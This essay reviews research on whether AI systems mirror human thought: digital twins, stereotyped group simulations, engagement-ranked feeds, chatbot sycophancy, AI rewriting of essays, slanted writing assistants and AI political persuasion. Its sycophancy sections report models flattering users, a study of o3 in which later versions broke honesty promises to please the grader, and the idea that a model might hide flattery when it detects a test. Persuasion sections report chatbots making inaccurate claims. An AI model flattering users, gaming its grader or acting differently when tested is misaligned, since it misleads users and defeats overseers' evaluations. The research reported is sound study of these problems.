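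The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Twins tended to know the correct answer to factual questions and to avoid people's usual errors of judgement. Zhang and Ma found examples of this in newer models. In a scenario designed to show that people fear harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but for five of the models the figure was between 0.2% and 9.4%. A misleading number normally sways people's estimates of how many African countries there are, but three models gave the correct figure, 54, at least 93% of the time. Most of the models reproduced between five and seven of 16 known biases, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this distortion may be shrinking.

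Models can also reproduce a bias because their training data describes it. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in an unpublished one. The twins may have reproduced findings from the psychology literature rather than the underlying behaviour, which is a good reason to test models on new experiments.

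### How models flatten groups

Twins are based on a particular person, but many simulations use only a label, such as "a Black woman" or "a person with impaired vision". *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four 2023 chatbots with those of 3,200 Americans. The study covered 16 identities and used open-ended questions.

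The team also asked people to answer as members of a group they did not belong to. For some groups, the chatbots' answers resembled these imitations more than what members wrote about themselves. When the question was what it is like to live in America, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures for "a person with impaired vision" and in 23 for "a White person". When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

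One plausible cause, Wang and colleagues suggest, is that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from somebody writing *about* blind people. Names may be a better cue, because they often appear beside an author's own text. When the team replaced "a Black man" in prompts with a name like Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black men but didn't fully match them.

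The chatbots also made members of a group sound alike. Their answers about being non-binary often described the same difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while real participants disagreed about pronouns and used different ones. People's answers were more varied in nearly every comparison, and raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as theirs. Later training is a more likely cause of this sameness than the cross-entropy penalty, which Wang and colleagues blame for rewarding likely text. A model minimises that penalty by copying the proportions in its training text, as the cinema pages showed, and all four models had been trained further to be chatbots.

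A model can make each group look more uniform while exaggerating the differences between groups. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents overstated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. If 60% of women and 40% of men wanted the council to buy the cinema, sampling at temperature 0.5 would change these figures to 69% and 31%. Both groups would become more uniform, and the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 38.

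### Three ways to serve a divided public

Whether an ordinary chatbot needs to reproduce people's opinions accurately depends on what it is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model whose users disagree. A model with *Overton pluralism* shows each user the range of reasonable views, so anyone who asks whether the town should buy the cinema gets the arguments for and against. A *steerable* model takes on a view at the user's request, such as that of a shopkeeper who opposes the purchase. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 30% of residents oppose the purchase, it argues against the purchase 30% of the time.

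A model that gives every user both sides does not present views in proportion to how common they are, because a rare view gets as much exposure as a common one. A model that answered in proportion would be a strange adviser, since the opinion each user heard would depend partly on chance. But a simulated survey needs proportional answers, and they come closest to fitting the claim that AI systems mirror human thought.

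In recent studies, models without special training have mostly done poorly at giving each answer as often as real people do. Smith found near-universal opinions, and Peng and colleagues found too little variation among their twins. Skobelev and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on real survey answers can largely restore the variety, but this requires surveying people first.

An easier fix is to adjust the simulated answers afterwards. Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of their sample to correct the digital twins' average on each personality question. This brought the overall distribution closer to people's, but it hardly improved the match between individuals and their twins. Another method, which reshaped the twins' answers to fit the human distribution, made the match between individuals and their twins worse. Such a correction might be acceptable to a polling company that needs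 only the totals, but it would be no use to someone who wanted a digital twin to negotiate on their behalf.

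## What optimising for engagement and approval does

Surveys record what people say they think, whereas social media feeds learn from what people click on, and chatbots learn partly from which answers people approve of. A defender of the mirror reading can say that these systems reflect their users, since clicks and approval are human behaviour, but people also click on things they would rather not see and like advice that serves them badly.

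### How a feed can favour a post that its readers dislike

Suppose residents are arguing online about their closed cinema. One post explains what reopening it would cost, and another calls everyone who wants it reopened a parasite. The table uses invented numbers to show how a ranking program might add up its weighted predictions for each post.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post about costs (%) | Insulting post (%) |
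|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Repost | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reply | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Stay for two minutes | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total score** | | **0.68** | **1.19** |

The insult ranks first because replies contribute 0.80 of its 1.19 score. The program counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. Now suppose that 60% of users say they want more posts like the one about costs, and 20% say they want more like the insult. If the company also predicted this answer and gave it a weight of 2, the post about costs would rank first, with a score of 1.88 to the insult's 1.59.

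Real feeds work in much the same way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's program in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Companies rarely learn what users say they want, because that takes surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", so they mostly rank by engagement.

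### Experiments on feeds

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed isn't proof that the ranking program is to blame. Later studies of YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations.

To allow for such choices, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows the average difference between the feeds, in standard deviations.

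| Users' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

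The program selected angrier political tweets, and users said they wanted these less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Users were reacting to single tweets, though, and their reactions may fade within minutes.

In longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and followed them for up to three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

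Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning off a ranking program might not undo its effects. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% of the users had been on the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effect of turning the program on as well as off. The table shows each effect in percentage points.

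| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of turning ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. A lack of participants can't explain the difference, since about 3,800 people took part in the comparison for turning ranking off and only about 1,200 in the one for turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues found that the program promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. They suggest that it led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. This is plausible, but the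 evidence on how turning ranking on affected which accounts people followed comes from only 556 people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default.

The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. On X, turning ranking on or off changed neither party loyalty nor people's feelings about the two parties, which fits the results from Meta. Opinions on current issues did change, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions move more quickly than political identity. Gauthier and colleagues describe another recent study on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed. This did affect how people felt about the other party. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it may be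 a poor test of what hostile posts do.

It is also unclear how much of the rightward shift on X came from optimising for engagement, because the experiment tested the program as a whole and can't show which part favoured conservative posts. An earlier study found that Twitter's program already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

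None of these studies can measure how ranking changes what people post. If angry posts get more attention, some users will learn to write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds would then understate the effect of ranking on culture.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can win approval by telling users that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that, on 3,027 requests for advice, models did so 48% more than people. This is a gap in percentage points, since The Decoder gives the human rate as 39% and the models' rates as 38 to 55 points higher. The models therefore endorsed the user about 87% of the time on average.

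These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers, so outright approval made up perhaps a quarter of the total. The answers that did neither may still have come across as approval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret a neutral answer that way.

The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that all the posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate of 0% results from how the team chose the posts, and the forum has its own norms. Still, the team reports that the finding holds when paid online workers judge the disputes instead.

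### Why chatbots flatter

Chatbots could pick up sycophancy from raters who like agreement. Even a mild preference would be enough, because preference training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that a small majority of raters prefer. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), found no clear preference for flattery among people. The team wrote two answers, one more flattering than the other, to each of 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

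Developers often use models instead of people to judge answers because models are cheaper, so some sycophancy may come from these automated raters. Reward models chose flattering answers at about the same rate as people, but often in different cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected such errors by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the flattering, wordy or vague answer was marked as worse. Across five such biases, this reduced the models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%.

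The flattery in that experiment was crude, and the raters were judging answers to someone else's question. Agreement may be more appealing when it is about the rater's own behaviour. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed a dispute of their own or imagined themselves in one, and rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones. If personal involvement explains the difference, users' ratings are likely to reward sycophancy more than paid raters' do.

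ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating, and OpenAI added the data as a new reward signal for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that these changes and the new signal together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

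Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI admitted in a post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

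This is good evidence that training on approval can go wrong, though OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the button data from that of the other changes. The fault was hard to catch because the company tested the update partly by asking whether users liked it, and a model that flatters people will tend to pass that test.

Commercial pressure can produce sycophancy even if nobody at a company wants it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic replies said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A company that chooses between two versions of a chatbot by seeing which one brings more people back may therefore choose the more flattering one. Replacing a model that users are attached to can also be costly. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025,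 so many people missed GPT-4o that the company quickly brought it back. These users may have missed it for reasons other than flattery, but a company that relies on subscriptions can't easily ignore them.

### What flattery does to users

To find out whether flattering advice changes people's judgement, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real dispute and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored than the criticised group on a scale from 1 to 7.

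| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies contained less about the other person's point of view.

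Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it changed their judgement just as much. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and participants who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected.

The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply at all. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, from criticism making them more apologetic, or from both. A more useful baseline would be people who had thought about the dispute alone or talked to a friend. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study does show that a single conversation with a chatbot can change what users intend to do, depending on whether it supports or criticises them. It would take a longer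 experiment to find out whether the effect lasts or adds up over months of use.

### When training rewards pleasing the grader

A chatbot can learn to agree with users simply because agreement has scored well. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what its *grader* rewards and doing that. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

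A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever users prefer what the grader rewards. The team therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies write loops the way their documents say the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The documents had to cover users' preferences too, because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

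Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

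In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before learning anything from the documents, so the drop to 9% came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

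This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI models simply mirror the human text they were trained on, because the model's behaviour also depended on what it had learned about the scoring. But the results come from one training run and from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in conversation. If a chatbot did learn the same strategy from a grader that predicts users' approval, it would flatter users whenever flattery scored well. It might also stop when it detected a test for sycophancy, which would make the problem harder to find.

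### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) responds to such worries by saying that the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company says it cares more about whether users got what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also began to suggest breaks during long sessions and said it had changed how it used feedback after the GPT-4o update.

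In the same statement, OpenAI says it does "pay attention to whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are a form of engagement too, and the experiments on flattery suggest that a chatbot can get them by giving bad advice. A person who asks a quick question every morning and is always told they are right spends little time in the product but counts as a daily user. OpenAI has also considered usage when making decisions about models. Its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the things the company measures when it tests a new version on a small group of users.

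Since then, OpenAI has gained a new reason to want frequent visits. It started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays.

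Paying for a Plus or Pro plan removes these advertisements, and people on the free plan can turn them off in return for fewer daily messages. When OpenAI began testing the advertisements, it promised that they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It has also promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the second promise would be harder to keep.

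Both promises matter more because of how the advertisements work. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model helps select the advertisement by interpreting what a user wants over several messages. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, which could make advertising harder to tell apart from advice. Meanwhile, people are asking for more advice. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer accounts, and that advice has overtaken writing. Flattery can do the most harm when people ask for advice, and some of them are deciding what to buy.

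None of this shows that OpenAI has broken either promise. The company can also argue that bad advice would drive users away in the long run, and that advertising pays for free access. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy first if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. Outsiders could partly check this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. That comparison would miss a change that affected every account, such as a new model that OpenAI chose because more people came back to it. To detect that, outsiders would need to know how much weight the company gives return visits when it decides which model to release.

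### Whether engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking can say that nobody forces people to click. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so it must have offered them something. On this view, the feed is angry because the public is angry, and critics are really objecting to other people's tastes.

The Twitter study partly supports this defence. Users wanted the tweets in their ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, so engagement contains some information about what people value. But the difference was tiny, and users wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. People may stop to read an insult, and even reply to it, while wishing it had not been there. A ranking program that treats their reply as a request for more has an accurate record of their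 behaviour but a wrong estimate of what they want.

Asking people what they want can still produce a one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the tweets that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the ranked feed, but largely because it left out tweets from political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. The team chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed. Even so, the result suggests that people can sincerely endorse a one-sided picture of their society.

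The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of group. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may regret favouring their own race or religion but be comfortable favouring their own party.

Comparing what people click on with what they endorse is a less useful test for chatbots, because people endorse flattery when asked. In the sycophancy experiments, participants rated flattery as better advice and trusted its source more. A company that replaced engagement data with a question such as "Was this answer helpful?" could therefore still train its chatbot to flatter. It might be better to ask weeks later, when the user knows how the advice turned out.

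## How AI changes what individual people write and believe

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter telling the council not to buy the closed cinema. If the chatbot changes "a daft idea" to "financially imprudent", it changes the wording but not the opinion. If it ends the letter with a call for further consultation, the resident is expressing a different opinion, perhaps without noticing. If the resident later tells a neighbour that the council ought to consult more widely, their own opinion may have changed too.

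AI's effects on what people write and on what they believe require different evidence, though people often conflate them. Comparing drafts of a letter shows whether its wording or the opinion it expresses has changed. Someone has to ask the writer what they now believe, ideally weeks later.

### What chatbots do to a draft

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and chatbots revise the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote short essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

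On a numerical measure of meaning, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The chatbots' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. This happened to some extent even when the chatbots were told to correct only the grammar.

The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a scale where 0 means the same words in the same proportions and 1 means no words in common, the students' revisions typically differed from their first drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the three models, and its general revisions averaged 0.48. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. Much of what the models cut was first-person writing, anecdotes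 and colloquial phrases.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the reason no longer supported it. It also dropped the "perhaps".

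This is good evidence about what models do to a text, because the same drafts went to people and to chatbots. The experts' comments asked for changes to the content, which might explain some of the rewriting, but the models changed the emotional language even more when they worked without the comments. The main limitation is that no author saw the chatbots' edits. The student might have noticed the reversed sentence and corrected it, and then the edit would not have changed the final text or anyone's opinion.

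### Essays and reviews that people chose to submit

To see what people accept when they write with AI, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 at random to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 either didn't use it or used it only lightly, for example to look something up, and their essays were much like those of the people who had worked alone. The other 27 had it write a large part of the essay.

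The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, for instance, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been, a difference of five or six essays. The heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

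People chose how heavily to use the chatbot, which weakens the claim that it made heavy users' essays neutral. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, since they were assigned at random, but the light users would dilute any effect. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. This is plausible, but the questionnaires they describe covered creativity, voice and attitudes to AI, so they had no separate record of what each person thought about money.

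The third part of the research looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, because people might take more care when their reputation is at stake. The conference forbids AI-written reviews, and senior researchers can see who wrote each one, but a detection program classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The team compared the two kinds of review on about 9,000 papers that had one of each. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to list clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to list a lack of it as a weakness. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

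The AI-written reviews also had higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 for the others, a much smaller gap than the "full point" reported in the paper's abstract. The comparison used reviews of the same papers, so the gap can't be explained by AI users reviewing better work. But reviewers who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient, and they might have cared less about clarity even without AI.

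### Writing assistants with a hidden opinion

Autocomplete can influence writers without producing the whole text. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Without telling the writers, the researchers had prompted the model to generate arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

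Other people then judged the opinion expressed in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few let the assistant write the whole post. The writers wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. People who finished quickly were more affected, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

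After the task, Jakesch and colleagues asked the writers for their own view. Among unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The assistant shifted these answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the 0.5 by which it shifted the opinions expressed in the posts.

Most writers didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments explain the whole effect, because the posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. One alternative is that people partly work out what they think from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation, though it describes its findings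 as not strictly causal. Suggestions arrive while a writer is still forming an idea, so they influence which thought feels natural to pursue next, much as news coverage influences which issues people consider important.

Later experiments extended the result to more serious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises follow-up work in which warnings did not reduce the assistant's influence. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented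 as static text, which suggests that the information in the suggestions was only part of the cause.

The assistants in these studies were unusually one-sided. In the original experiment, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. But the researchers produced this bias with only a couple of lines of hidden instructions, and a company could do the same. Both teams measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so the studies don't show how long the change lasts.

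### Talking through a dilemma

Rahman and colleagues tested AI models that had no secret instructions to take a side, which is closer to how most people use chatbots for advice. They had 200 Americans advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told each model to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

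After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire on their values, answering on a six-point scale. The researchers calculated how much more importance each person gave to personal values, such as independence, achievement and power, than to social ones, such as tradition, security and concern for others. This difference shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who talked to a chatbot than among those who read the summary. The three chatbots had very similar effects. Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and power higher, and they did not report caring much less about others.

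The shift was temporary. Everyone then advised on a third dilemma without AI, and by the end of that task the groups no longer differed detectably. The whole session typically lasted under half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes. The conversations seem to have changed which values were on people's minds without changing their lasting priorities. This could still matter to someone who makes a decision right after the conversation.

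The cause of the fading is less certain than the fading itself. People who talked to a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than those who read the summary, and the extra thinking may itself have had some effect. Comparing a chatbot with a summary also can't show how a chatbot differs from a friend, who might have dwelt on the salary just as much. People's advice reused words and ideas from their own conversation, but Rahman and colleagues found no evidence that advice from users of the same chatbot became more alike.

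### Chatbots that try to persuade

Larger effects appear when researchers tell a chatbot to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The study covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points in an average version of the experiment.

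Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, increased the shift in opinion by only about 0.4 points. Ten times as much computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points. The later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart. An instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less effective than the instruction to supply facts.

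Experiments by Lin and colleagues on real elections found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for that candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100. The effects reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, possibly because people hold firmer views about a famous candidate than about a policy they have barely considered. Facts mattered here too. PsyPost reports that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

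Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. The 2025 British experiments found that talking to a chatbot was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a chatbot had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor tailored ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Tailoring added little in either study.

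### Why experts lost to a chatbot

A more demanding baseline is a skilled human given the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on policy issues, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the chatbots moved it.

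| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, did paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

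The chatbots' main advantage seems to be how much they can write. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than the coached debaters. This result doesn't show exactly why claims persuade. A longer list may look like a stronger case, or it may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. The experiment also slowed the humans down a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

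After the 2025 studies, the researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that nobody knew why reciting facts made chatbots, but not people, more persuasive (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The later experiments suggest that the difference may be smaller than it seemed, since people who made more claims were also more persuasive.

Another experiment measured actions as well as opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, though its staff may be more persuasive in person than in a text chat.

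### True and false claims

A chatbot can change someone's mind without distorting their beliefs. Suppose a resident believes that the council flooded the cinema on purpose, and a chatbot changes their mind by pointing to the plumber's report of a burst pipe. If the report is right, the resident's belief is now more accurate.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence of this kind. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, and belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. On the mirror reading, one could say the model gave people facts that others had already established and written down. But language models have also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs,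 according to later work by Costello's team cited in the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Whether the council should buy the cinema has no correct answer in the same sense, so researchers can check the accuracy of the claims that changed someone's opinion, but not whether the new opinion is closer to the truth. In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply plenty of facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to the facts.

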